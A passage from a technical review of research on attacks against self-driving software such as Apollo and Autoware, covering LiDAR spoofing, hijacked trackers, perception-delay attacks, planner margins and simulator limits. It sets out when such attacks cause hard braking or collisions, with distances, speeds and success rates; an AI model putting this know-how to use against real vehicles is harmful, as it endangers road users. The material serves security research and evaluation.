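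Real driving software sometimes prevents this. Zhang and colleagues found that Apollo smooths trajectories before prediction and may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. For this reason, they doubt that one published attack would work against Apollo. The attack used small LiDAR errors to make a parked car appear about to drive off, but Apollo wouldn't predict any movement for such a car. A hijacked tracker might get past this check if the false speed it assigned were high enough.

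Apollo also chooses between several prediction methods. It uses a neural network, the target of earlier attacks, only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the forecast mostly follows the lane. A research pipeline that sends every object through the neural network will therefore overstate how often such an attack works. Researchers in one cited study also found it much harder to sustain a prediction error for six frames than to cause it in one.

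Errors in the car's estimate of its own position can have similar effects, because the software uses that estimate to place every other object on the map. Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimate by less than a metre in recorded data. In one scene, the prediction software then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the self-driving car, although the detections were correct.

### The error propagation graph

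Zhang and colleagues devised the System Error Propagation Graph to compare attacks across a whole driving system. Its nodes are attacks (such as a patch or LiDAR spoofing), internal errors (such as a hijacked tracker) and physical consequences (such as a collision or hard braking). An error passes from one node to the next only if it meets the conditions on the link between them.

Each node has up to six attributes: how closely the attacker controls the error (precision), how reliably it recurs from frame to frame (continuity), how near it is to the victim vehicle (distance), how intense it is, whether the victim vehicle is moving, and whether the error changes over time. By default, an error passes its attributes on to the next error, but tracking and prediction can change them.

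| Transition | Main condition | Possible change to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Into tracking | Medium continuity; the error changes over time | Continuity rises from medium to high |
| Into prediction | High continuity; the error changes over time | Distance shrinks from medium to close |
| Through fusion | The attacked sensor's error dominates | Fusion may weaken or remove the error |
| Into planning | Often a particular traffic situation | A wrong object becomes a wrong decision |
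| Into braking or a collision | The error is close and the victim vehicle is moving | The car's behaviour changes |

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with the ghost car created by LiDAR spoofing. If the ghost is directly in front of the vehicle, the error can pass from detection to planning and cause hard braking without relying on tracking or prediction, but current equipment cannot easily produce a ghost that close.

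The more feasible route starts with a moving ghost object at medium range. The ghost may appear in only some frames, but tracking can turn it into a continuous object, and prediction can extend its path until it conflicts with the vehicle's own. The planner then brakes for a close conflict, although the false points are still some distance away.

The rule that tracking raises continuity applies better to invented objects than to hidden ones. In Jia and colleagues' settings, an invented object needs six detections in a row to become a track, so intermittent success may be enough, while a hidden object needs 60 misses in a row to lose its track. Zhang and colleagues account for this elsewhere by marking attacks that remove objects as requiring high continuity from the start.

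Several of the eight findings drawn from the graphs concern conditions that are hard to meet outdoors. Weather, lighting and incomplete knowledge of the target reduce precision. Errors are harder to produce when they have to persist or occur close to the vehicle. Tracking and prediction can compensate for distance, but only if the original error is fairly precise and continuous.

Two specialists built each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements. When 15 other researchers each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well, at least 90% judged it correct or largely correct on every aspect, but only 53% were satisfied with how it handled uncertainty.

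### When fusion passes an error on

Fusion passes an error on when the attacked sensor dominates the combined result, as it always does in a camera-only system. If the system also uses LiDAR, a patch may hide a parked car from the camera, but the car can stay in the object list because the LiDAR still detects its rear end.

The effect of an attack also depends on how fusion resolves disagreements between sensors. If fusion keeps any object that one sensor detects, an attacker has to fool every sensor to hide the parked car, but only one to add a ghost. If two sensors have to agree, a ghost in one sensor has no effect, but hiding the car from one sensor is enough. Neural networks that combine raw camera and LiDAR data have no explicit rule for this, so it is harder to predict which sensor will dominate.

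Attacks can get around fusion in at least two ways. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack that uses a physical object shaped to deceive the camera and LiDAR together, and another that alters only the LiDAR data, in a region where LiDAR outweighs the camera. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that they list, researchers had tested only four against a system with fusion. For most attacks on tracking, researchers assume that detection relies on cameras, so the effect on a car with several kinds of sensor is uncertain.

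A source can also dominate because no other source covers the same area. This happens when cars share sensor data, since another vehicle may report an object that the car's own sensors can't detect. According to *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, there is still no reliable way for a car to ignore shared data when its own sensors are sufficient without also losing coverage of hidden objects.

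Fusion can create errors when each sensor's data is accurate but one stream arrives late. Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in a recorded scene by one second and passed it, with current camera images, to BEVFusion, a widely used fusion network. The network put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A car at 40 km/h moves 11 metres in one second, so the LiDAR data and the camera images showed noticeably different scenes. BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to LiDAR delay, and other networks might be less affected.

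### Delay as a separate path

An attack that slows perception doesn't have to put a false object in a particular place, but it also exploits tracker memory. The software keeps each tracker for R frames after its last match, so if false boxes keep appearing in different parts of the image, the number of trackers can grow to many times the detector's limit for a single frame.

*SlowTrack* exploited this with small changes to the camera image. Under this attack, a pipeline that combined the YOLOv5 detector with SORT, a simple Kalman-filter tracking method, took 1,082 milliseconds to process each frame. Two earlier attacks on detection, Overload and Phantom Sponges, resulted in times of 411 and 199 milliseconds on the same graphics card.

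For *SlowPerception*, Ma and colleagues used a projector that cost around $500 and filmed a U-turn and a left turn in car parks. In these tests, they counted an average of 1,918 trackers, and about 99% of the resulting delay came from tracking.

Both studies tested how such delays affect complete driving software. They measured the delay separately and injected it into the software, so the simulated cameras never recorded the attack. They ran each condition ten times.

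| Attack | Software and simulator | Scenario | Result | Earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SlowTrack* | Apollo, LGSVL | Another vehicle changes lane | Crashes in 80–100% of runs | 0–50% |
| *SlowTrack* | Apollo, LGSVL | Junction with a stop sign | Crashes in 90–100% of runs | 0–50% |
| *SlowPerception* | Apollo, LGSVL | Vehicle merges ahead, 25–35 mph | Collisions in 80–100% of runs | 0% |
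| *SlowPerception* | PASS, CARLA | Stop sign, 25–35 mph | Violations in 100% of runs | 0–20% |

The *SlowTrack* tests included runs without an attack, and none ended in a crash, so delay is a plausible cause of the crashes. The reported average of about 30% for earlier attacks combines two rather different results, about 20% for Phantom Sponges and 41% for Overload. (The introduction to the paper gives *SlowTrack*'s own rate as 70%, but the eight results in its table average 95%.)

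However, the crash rates don't fit the measured delays very well. With a tracking method called BoT-SORT, Phantom Sponges took about 2.5 seconds per frame and caused crashes in 40% and 50% of runs in the two scenarios. With another method, ByteTrack, *SlowTrack* took only about 0.6 seconds per frame but caused crashes in 80% and 90%. With ten runs per condition, chance could explain some differences, but probably not a reversal this large. *SlowTrack* took its injected delays from the SORT measurements alone, yet it reports different crash rates for four tracking methods and doesn't explain why they differ. Its results are better evidence that delay can cause crashes than of any precise relationship between delay and crash rate.

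The *SlowPerception* results are easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues injected a delay of about 0.94 seconds, the average they measured for the fastest of their three pipelines, rather than the overall average of 2.5 seconds. At 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), the car travels roughly 10 to 15 metres during the injected delay. The reported average of 97% includes both collisions and stop-line violations, and the average for collisions alone was 93%.

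They also adapted *SlowTrack* and Phantom Sponges to the projector. Both produced delays of only about 0.3 seconds and caused no collisions, though *SlowTrack* led to stop-line violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph. *SlowTrack*'s earlier crash rate of 95% therefore depended on a delay that it achieved by altering the image digitally, not with a projector. The higher rate for *SlowPerception* depends on the assumption that a delay measured in a car park would also occur at road speed.

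Zhang and colleagues class delay as an error that causes harm only in some situations, because its effect depends on the relative speeds of the vehicles. A one-second delay may do no harm on an empty road. The published tests use situations in which a prompt reaction matters. They count crashes and violations but not unnecessary stops, although an outdated object list might keep a car braking for a vehicle that has already left its lane.

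*Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested such a situation with a sticker attack on a car following another vehicle. All 40 runs ended in a collision, and the car appeared to respond to an earlier state of the road. The attack also caused some perception errors, so delay alone may not explain every crash.

In an experiment without an attacker, *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added fixed delays to end-to-end driving models. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, collision rates ranged from 0% to 25%. They rose sharply at about 150 milliseconds and reached 83% to 100% at 200 milliseconds. In the *SlowPerception* tests, by contrast, Apollo had no collisions with delays of up to about 300 milliseconds. The delay at which driving becomes dangerous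 probably differs between systems.

Attacks are difficult to compare because, as Gu and colleagues warn, the published figures use different measures and baselines. *SlowLiDAR*, for example, measured the increase in processing time on six LiDAR pipelines but did not test the effect on a driving vehicle.

Newer detectors remove one source of delay by not using non-maximum suppression. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. Detection took no longer than usual, but tracking slowed substantially. Under a realistic limit on how much the attack could alter the image, the whole pipeline slowed only modestly, and tracking methods that spend most of their time matching boxes missed no deadlines. Severe delays appeared only when the attack could alter the image more strongly.

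## How the planner turns a wrong list of obstacles into a wrong decision

The planner works mainly from the list of tracked objects and their predicted paths, so a ghost car on that list has the same effect as a real car in the same place. Whether the planner brakes for it depends on rules about distance, width and braking force. Many of these rules are public for Apollo and Autoware.

### The distance-time graph

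*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the planner that dozens of Baidu's cars had used since September 2017. The planner chooses a path and then a speed, which takes less than 100 milliseconds on average. To choose the path, it marks stationary, slow and oncoming obstacles along the lane and looks for a smooth line past them.

For the speed step, the planner draws a graph with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the chosen path on the vertical axis. If an obstacle's predicted movement would make its bounding box overlap the car's at some point on the path, the planner blocks the matching times and distances on the graph. A car parked in the lane 50 metres ahead becomes a horizontal band at 50 metres that spans the whole time axis. A lead car driving at 30 km/h becomes a band that climbs by 8.3 metres every second, and a pedestrian crossing the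 road becomes a short block. An obstacle that never overlaps the path blocks nothing, so the speed step ignores it.

The speed plan is a curve that starts at zero, and its slope is the car's speed. It cannot pass through a blocked region, and it cannot fall, because the car doesn't reverse in normal driving. If the car stops for the parked car, the curve levels off below the band. If it follows the lead car, the curve climbs below the sloping band. When an obstacle moves into or across the path, the car can yield, so the curve passes below the region, or overtake, so the curve passes above it.

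Fan and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that cuts in 40 metres ahead after two seconds. A car travelling at 40 km/h will have covered only 22 metres by then, so it has to yield. To overtake, it would need to average more than 72 km/h.

The planner first searches a coarse grid for a rough curve, which settles whether to yield or overtake, and then smooths the result. The search looks for the curve S(t) with the lowest cost:

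C = w₁∫g(S′ − V_ref)dt + w₂∫(S″)²dt + w₃∫(S‴)²dt + w₄·C_obs

The first term penalises departures from the reference speed V_ref. The next two penalise acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the last penalises closeness to obstacles. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts. The smoothing step adds firm limits on speed, acceleration, braking and jerk, but Fan and colleagues give them only as symbols.

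The formula has no term for uncertainty about whether an obstacle exists. Once a ghost car has a track and a predicted path across the lane, it blocks the same region as a real car would.

An obstacle can also slow the car without blocking its path. According to daobook's *Planning Speed Bounds Decider Introduction*, a copy of Apollo's documentation, the planner sets a speed limit for every point along the path based on the map, the curvature and any obstacle the car has to steer around. If a tracker's estimate of an obstacle's position drifts only partway into the lane, the car may therefore slow down without stopping.

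### Margins and stopping rules

Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise Planner* follows moving vehicles in the car's path, stops for stationary or very slow obstacles there, slows down beside obstacles close to the path and ignores the rest. The listed criteria for sorting obstacles include the object's class, its speed and its sideways distance from the planned trajectory. The planner considers a moving vehicle outside the path only if that vehicle's most likely predicted path crosses the car's own. Autoware also stores the probability that each object exists, but the listed criteria don't include it.

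The sideways margins vary by module. A configuration in Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* sets a hard margin of 0.7 metres for parked vehicles and adds a soft margin of 0.3 metres.

When Autoware's newer stop module finds an obstacle in the car's way, it sets a stopping point a fixed distance in front of the obstacle and calculates how hard the car would have to brake. If the required braking exceeds a set limit, the module cancels the stop, because its designers did not intend it for emergencies. A ghost car that appears very close may therefore affect this module less than one further away.

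The module also guards against unstable detection. If the nearest obstacle it was stopping for disappears from its list, the module keeps that obstacle on the list for a set time, unless a new obstacle to stop for has appeared. This helps when detection briefly misses a real obstacle, but it also keeps a ghost car on the list after detection stops reporting it.

A separate emergency-braking module handles close obstacles. At 40 km/h, Autoware's safe-distance formula gives 33.7 metres with the default settings, but the module checks only the next 1.5 seconds of the car's path, or 16.7 metres. It would not trigger until a parked car was that close. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 15.8 metres to stop, so it would just avoid a collision. At 70 km/h, the module would check about 29 metres, but the car would need 41 to stop and would hit the parked car at roughly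 43 km/h.

According to a reply in felixf4xu's forum thread *How to simulate the AEB function from autonomous_emergency_braking package*, the emergency braking module is usually off by default. Even when it is on, it may not react to a hijacked tracker. In its point-cloud mode, it needs a cluster of at least ten LiDAR points to react, and a shifted tracker doesn't create points in the lane. It would react only if the operator had also set it to use the object list.

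### One road, two shifted trackers

The effect of a shifted tracker is easiest to see with Apollo's rule for stationary obstacles, which Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Too Afraid to Drive*. Apollo 5.0 adds a 0.4-metre buffer to each obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's width of 2.11 metres. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car can't use any other lane, and an obstacle stands on the right. The lane is then open as long as the obstacle's left side is at least 2.51 metres from the lane's left edge.

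In the first run, a car is parked at the kerb with its near side 35 centimetres outside the lane, which puts it 3.85 metres from the lane's left edge. The lane appears blocked once the car's tracker has moved 1.34 metres inwards. In the second run, a lead car 1.8 metres wide has stopped in the middle of the lane, with its left side 0.85 metres from the left edge. The lane appears open once that car's tracker has moved 1.66 metres to the right. At a false sideways speed of 1.5 m/s, the decision flips after 0.9 seconds in the first run and 1.1 seconds in the second. It could flip sooner if the software treats the car as moving and predicts its path.

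The outcome depends on the car's speed and its distance from the false obstacle. A car travelling at speed v has to decelerate at v²/(2d) to stop within distance d, ignoring delays and the gap it keeps in front of the obstacle. The table applies this formula to the first run and assumes that the false obstacle lasts two seconds, which is how long a displaced tracker lasts in Jia and colleagues' main settings.

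| Distance when the lane appears blocked | Braking needed at 40 km/h | Speed after 2 s | Braking needed at 70 km/h | Speed after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.2 m/s² | 31 km/h | 3.8 m/s² | 43 km/h |
| 30 m | 2.1 m/s² | 25 km/h | 6.3 m/s² | 25 km/h |
| 15 m | 4.1 m/s² | 10 km/h | 12.6 m/s² | cannot stop in time |

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, classify braking of 3.5 m/s² or more as hard. By that standard, the false obstacle causes hard braking if it is within about 18 metres at 40 km/h, or within 54 metres at 70 km/h. The same shift at 50 metres therefore causes a gentle slowdown at 40 km/h and hard braking at 70 km/h.

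The earlier estimate for a hijacked tracker assumed an almost complete stop within two seconds, which requires braking at about 6 m/s². At 40 km/h, a planner that brakes only as hard as necessary would brake this hard only if the obstacle appeared about 10 metres ahead. If Autoware's stop module had a braking limit of 6 m/s², it would cancel the stop if the obstacle were any closer. The attack would then cause hard braking only if the false obstacle appeared between about 10 and 18 metres ahead at 40 km/h, or between 32 and 54 metres at 70 km/h.

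In the second run, the planner first prepares to stop for the lead car. Once the lead car's tracked position has moved far enough, the planner switches to driving past it on the left side of the lane. The real car is still in the middle, so the self-driving car would hit it with an overlap of more than a metre.

The change of plan does no harm at first, because the planner can still brake if the tracker recovers. If the error begins 50 metres from the lead car and lasts one second, the braking needed afterwards rises from 1.2 to 1.6 m/s² at 40 km/h and from 3.8 to 6.2 m/s² at 70 km/h. At 70 km/h, a two-second error would raise it to 17 m/s², far more than the brakes can deliver.

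A lead car that is still moving leaves much more time before a collision. If both cars are driving at 40 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the self-driving car speeds up to 50 km/h because its lane looks empty, it takes at least seven seconds to reach the lead car. A short error would probably not cause a collision unless the lead car braked during it.

### Stopping for harmless objects

The same safety margins can stop a car even when its perception is working correctly. Wan and colleagues looked for cases where harmless objects beside the road, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, make the planner give up a normal manoeuvre. They call these planner flaws semantic denial-of-service vulnerabilities, because the software keeps running but the car doesn't reach its destination.

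The hard part was defining when a stop is unnecessary. Wan and colleagues wrote rules, called planning invariants, based on ordinary driving norms. One rule requires the car to keep driving if every nearby object is stationary and outside the lane. Their tool, PlanFuzz, placed objects within 80 metres of the car, moved any that didn't meet the rule's conditions to the nearest permitted position, and ran the planner. It kept the arrangements that came closest to causing a stop, varied them and tried again. It measured how close each one came using values inside the planner's code, such as the difference between the remaining lane width and the car's width.

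PlanFuzz gave the planner the true position, size and type of every object, so a perception error could not have caused any of the stops PlanFuzz found.

The tests covered Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14, which belongs to the older generation of Autoware. Each search started from a moment in one of 40 LGSVL drives, which covered eight situations such as following a lane, changing lanes and crossing a junction. The paper gives the number of starting moments as 28,789 in its evaluation but 11,912 in its introduction.

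PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Two were in Autoware, and seven were in both versions of Apollo, including 6.0, the latest at the time. Eight of the nine could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. In a comparison on selected starting points, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

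The simplest flaw comes from the lane-width rule. Some urban lanes are only 2.7 metres wide. If there is an object just outside each edge of such a lane, Apollo's two buffers reduce the usable width to 1.9 metres, which is less than the width of the car, even though the lane is empty. Autoware.AI had a similar rule with a buffer of 1.2 metres.

When Wan and colleagues ran the complete Autoware software in LGSVL, the car began to brake as soon as it detected two boxes beside the road. It stopped about 10 metres before them and was still there half an hour later. They also drove a real car along a marked lane 3.5 metres wide, past a cardboard box and a bin, and fed the recorded LiDAR data to Autoware, whose planner decided to stop in every frame. A person was driving, so this confirms the software's decision but not how the car would have behaved.

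Other flaws came from misjudged intentions. At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived first, but it counted among them parked bicycles up to five metres from the centre of a lane, including some that were off the road. In the simulation, the car waited indefinitely at an empty junction. In another case, the car gave up a lane change because a vehicle was following it in its own lane.

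Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The rest came from cautious margins or cautious assumptions about other road users. These flaws are hard to remove because a smaller margin might lead to more collisions. Fan and colleagues had described the same conflict between safety and "passability" in Apollo's planner four years earlier.

Wan and colleagues cite a video in which traffic cones that weren't blocking the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes. The in-car display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, but there is no official explanation.

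In these cases the planner makes a wrong decision from a correct object list, so repairing the detector wouldn't help. In a perception attack the list itself is wrong, and stopping may be a sensible response to it. In a simulator test of such an attack, a car that stops beside a row of parked vehicles might have stopped there even without the attack. A benign run shows this only if it contains the same vehicles.

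The two problems can also add up. A single car parked at the edge of a 2.7-metre lane leaves 2.3 metres under Apollo's rule, which is just enough. Shifting the car's tracker by 19 centimetres would block the lane, whereas a 3.5-metre lane would require a shift of 99 centimetres. An ordinary localisation error might be large enough to block the narrower lane without any attacker.

### Cruise control and emergency braking with false objects

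Controllers simpler than Apollo's planner depend on the object list in the same way. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested two of them in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, using a simulator they don't name. Adaptive cruise control kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated when the time to collision (TTC) fell below 1.2 seconds.

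An AEB system that brakes when the TTC falls to T seconds can stop the car for a stationary obstacle only if the car's speed is no more than 2a(T − t), where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. With T = 1.2 seconds, a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², that limit is 8.4 m/s, or about 30 km/h. At higher speeds, the system reduces the force of the impact but can't prevent it, so cruise control or the planner has to slow the car earlier.

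Ganiuly and colleagues first ran six scenarios 120 times each without an attack, for 720 baseline runs. They then inserted errors directly into the object data, mimicking those that LiDAR attacks cause.

| Injected error | Scenario | Result under attack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car disappears for more than 0.4 s | Highway | Collisions in 27.3% of runs | No collisions |
| Lead car disappears | Stop-and-go traffic | Gap below 1 m in 34.6% of runs | 2.3% |
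| Phantom obstacle | Highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | 6.1% across all scenarios |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | Highway | TTC below 1 s in 18.7% of runs | Lowest TTC 1.6 s |
| Object flickers between frames | Several | Braking oscillates in 52.4% of runs | No oscillation |

The collisions happened after the lead car reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds later than in the baseline runs. The delay is consistent with trackers that need several detections before they report an object.

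The results for phantom obstacles depend on the controller reacting immediately. In 72.6% of the false braking events, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a slower confirmation rule might have filtered it out. When Ganiuly and colleagues required three consecutive frames before emergency braking, false braking fell by 63.7%. A separate rule, which slowed the car when perception became unstable, cut the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened the average journey by 6.8%. With every safeguard on, collisions fell by 68.9% across all scenarios and false emergency braking fell by 54.1%.

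Some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. AEB triggered in 6.1% of the baseline runs, although TTC never fell below 1.6 seconds in any of them and the trigger was 1.2 seconds. The highest reported deceleration during baseline emergency braking was 6.0 m/s², yet 4.8% of baseline events reportedly exceeded 6.5 m/s². It is believable that vanishing objects lead to collisions and phantom objects to needless braking, but the exact percentages are weak evidence, especially about a full-stack system with a tracker like Apollo's.

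### Which errors change the decision

Most perception errors have no effect on braking. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many do by calculating the braking each error would demand. They tested three perception systems on recorded drives from two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, without an attacker.

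For a phantom at distance R, with closing speed Δv and reaction time t, the braking needed in one frame is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

False Speed Reduction multiplies the average of these values by the phantom's duration to give the total speed the car would lose unnecessarily, so a phantom can score highly by lasting a long time. For a missed object, Maximum Deceleration Rate is the highest braking demand at any moment during the miss, so one dangerous moment is enough for a high score. It uses a version of the formula that also accounts for the object's own acceleration.

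In one recorded drive at about 8 m/s (29 km/h), a phantom obstacle stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking was mild, at most 1.6 m/s², but the speed loss added up to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). The time to collision never fell below three seconds, so an alarm set at two seconds would not have gone off.

With Kaul and colleagues' reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the same formula shows that a car slows by 2.6 m/s from 40 km/h, and by 8.6 m/s from 70 km/h, when a false obstacle appears 50 metres ahead and lasts two seconds. Both reductions exceed the researchers' threshold of 2.5 m/s for a critical phantom.

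Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds, depending on the system, dataset and measure. The number of errors was also a poor measure of their effect on driving. On the nuScenes dataset, the AB3DMOT system produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and caused about 50% more unnecessary speed loss in total.

The share of harmless errors is probably higher still. Kaul and colleagues first filtered out errors that could not lead to a collision, but this filter ignored lanes and road edges and removed almost none. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical were outside the vehicle's path, and the median distance to the side was more than 20 metres. A stricter filter kept only 2% of missed objects and 1% of phantoms. The measures describe what a planner would have to do, without showing what any planner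 did. Kaul and colleagues recommend them for finding cases to examine, not for certifying safety.

Pham Cong and colleagues put the question to the planner itself. They insert a hypothetical object at one location after another and check whether the planner's action changes. For a planner π and a scene S, the set of sensitive locations is

Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {object at x}) ≠ π(S) }

The main planner keeps the car's speed, decelerates if an object in its path requires braking of at least 1.0 m/s², or brakes hard if the required braking is at least 3.5 m/s². At 40 km/h on an empty road, a stationary object within about 62 metres would change the action. If the car is already decelerating for something else, only an object within about 18 metres would change it. If the car is already braking hard, the planner has no stronger action left, so the sensitive area is empty and a second ghost car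 would make no difference.

Hiding objects works differently, because its effect depends on the set of detections behind the current action, which Pham Cong and colleagues call the action's support. If two cars in the lane each require hard braking, hiding one changes nothing, so an attacker would have to hide both. In the stopped lead car example, the support is a single car, so shifting one tracker is enough.

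Pham Cong and colleagues developed this method to save computing time. A detector first examines a small, low-resolution image, then looks more closely at only the regions that could affect the decision. The low-resolution image alone led to the same action as a high-resolution one in 92.7% of frames on nuScenes, 85.3% on Argoverse 2 and 78.8% on Argoverse-HD, a third dataset. Most frames required no braking, which helps explain how so many errors could leave the action unchanged. With the closer look, agreement rose to between 97.5% and 98.7%, and the method used about a quarter of the pixels.

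Removing either part of the search made the method correct fewer of the wrong actions. Without the sensitive locations, it corrected 5 to 11 percentage points fewer. Without the support, it corrected only 39% to 44%, compared with 87% to 92% for the full method.

These numbers are for ordinary errors, not errors an attacker aimed at the sensitive locations. The size of the sensitive area also depends on the planner, and the three-action controller is much simpler than Apollo's.

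In a closed-loop test on 155 routes in CARLA, each driven three times, a simplified version of the method reduced unnecessary hard braking to 3.07 events per drive, from 3.97 with full high-resolution perception. It also missed fewer situations that required braking, 0.28 per drive instead of 0.33, though that difference could be due to chance. Even without an attack, the car braked hard unnecessarily about three times per drive with the best of these systems.

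## What production-grade simulators measure, and what they leave out

Most published crash and braking rates for attacks on complete driving software come from simulators. Researchers often call these simulators "production-grade" and the driving software "industry-grade", which can make the results sound more representative of real driving than they are.

### What the labels mean

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, call the LGSVL simulator "production-grade" and Apollo "industry-grade". Ma and colleagues use both labels for their *ControlLoc* tests, and Wang and colleagues also call LGSVL production-grade. The three papers share an author, Ningfei Wang, so the labels partly reflect how one circle of researchers writes. LG's own paper calls the simulator "high fidelity".

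In practice, "production-grade" means that a simulator produces fairly detailed sensor data and can run complete industrial driving software. "Industry-grade" means that a company developed the driving software for real vehicles. Cao and colleagues call Apollo industry-grade, citing a ranking that put it among the top four developers of self-driving cars. But the ranking was of developers, not of Apollo 5.0, the public release used in the test.

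Neither label is a certification, although there is formal guidance on judging simulators, including United Nations guidelines that cover simulation tools for automated vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, and argues that the evidence a simulator needs depends on its use. A simulator might be good enough to find failures or compare two software versions, but not to estimate how often a car will crash. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, likewise thought that fidelity depends on the purpose.

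### How LGSVL works

*LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built on Unity, a video game engine. The program simulates the car's surroundings, including traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day. Some of its scenes are copies of real places, such as the one of Borregas Avenue in Sunnyvale, California, that Ma and colleagues used. LGSVL can export a detailed map of a scene in the format that Apollo or Autoware needs, so the car's map matches its surroundings more closely than a real map might.

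The simulated sensors include cameras, LiDAR, radar, GPS and motion sensors. LGSVL matches the settings of some real products, such as the Velodyne VLP-16 LiDAR, and produces point clouds in the same format. A program called a bridge passes the sensor data to Apollo and returns Apollo's driving commands. LGSVL then moves the car and generates new sensor data from the car's new position.

Rong and colleagues describe LGSVL's model of vehicle dynamics as basic, though users can connect a more detailed one from another program. LGSVL can also skip perception and give the planner the true position of every object, so a test "with Apollo in LGSVL" doesn't necessarily include Apollo's perception.

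LG suspended active development of its simulator on 1 January 2022 and planned no further releases or bug fixes. According to meeting notes from the Autoware Foundation (2022), LG had moved its engineers to other work and would not renew its membership. The simulator's code is still public, but the last release depends on an LG web service to download scenes and start simulations. LG promised only a "reasonable effort" to keep that service running until at least the end of June 2022 and had no plans to publish the service's code.

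*SlowTrack*, *SlowPerception* and *ControlLoc* all appeared after LG stopped work on the simulator, which makes their results harder to repeat, especially with newer versions of Apollo.

### What researchers use now

CARLA is now the most common choice. Lambertenghi and colleagues found it in 45 of 235 studies, compared with fewer than a dozen for LGSVL. CARLA's designers made it mainly for machine-learning research, and Rong and colleagues noted in 2020 that connecting such simulators to complete driving software usually took considerable extra work. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) has since connected CARLA to Apollo, with Apollo's own perception running on the raw sensor data. Some earlier studies instead gave Apollo the true positions of objects.

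AWSIM is an open-source simulator for Autoware from the Japanese company TIER IV. Like LGSVL, it runs on Unity. It sends simulated sensor data to Autoware through ROS 2, the messaging system that Autoware already uses.

Neural reconstruction starts from a recording of a real drive. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs and can show it from slightly different positions. The images can be more realistic, but participants in *In the Driver's Seat* said materials, reflections and deformation were still difficult to reproduce. This matters for perception attacks because a printed patch may work only if the camera records its colours accurately. If researchers add the patch to the scene afterwards, its appearance is still simulated, however realistic the street looks.

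*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents another platform for testing attacks, built on CARLA, that can combine simulation with physical equipment. Its software-in-the-loop mode runs the real driving software and simulates everything else. Its hardware-in-the-loop mode adds physical components, and its vehicle-in-the-loop mode connects the simulation to a real vehicle. The platform includes ten physical attacks and supports Apollo, openpilot and several commercial cars, including Teslas. The paper describes the platform but reports no attack success rates.

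There is some reason to expect such combinations to help. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests with real driving. Only the mixed-reality tests, which combine real and virtual elements, reproduced the system failures seen in real driving.

Ready-made tools for testing attacks are still uncommon. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight earlier test platforms and listed only two, PASS and SafeBench, as supporting physical attacks.

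### Rendering an attack or injecting its effect

One way to simulate an attack is to put the altered object in the scene and let the simulated sensors record it. Cao and colleagues did this with a traffic cone they had reshaped so that neither the camera nor the LiDAR software would detect it. They placed the cone in the middle of a single-lane road in LGSVL and had Apollo drive towards it at 30 km/h. Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, and stopped in all 100 runs with a normal cone.

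Rendering the cone in the simulator lets researchers test every step from the simulated sensor data to the driving commands. They don't have to estimate the cone's apparent size or the number of consecutive missed detections, because both follow from the car's movement. The test still assumes that real sensors would record a real cone in much the same way.

Cao and colleagues tested parts of this assumption. They recorded a 3D-printed cube with a LiDAR on a real car, and Apollo's LiDAR software detected it in only 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube. This test used a cube instead of the cone, an earlier version of the software, and no camera. To test both sensors, they printed the cone at about one-seventh of its full size and recorded it on a miniature road. It escaped detection in 18 of 20 positions.

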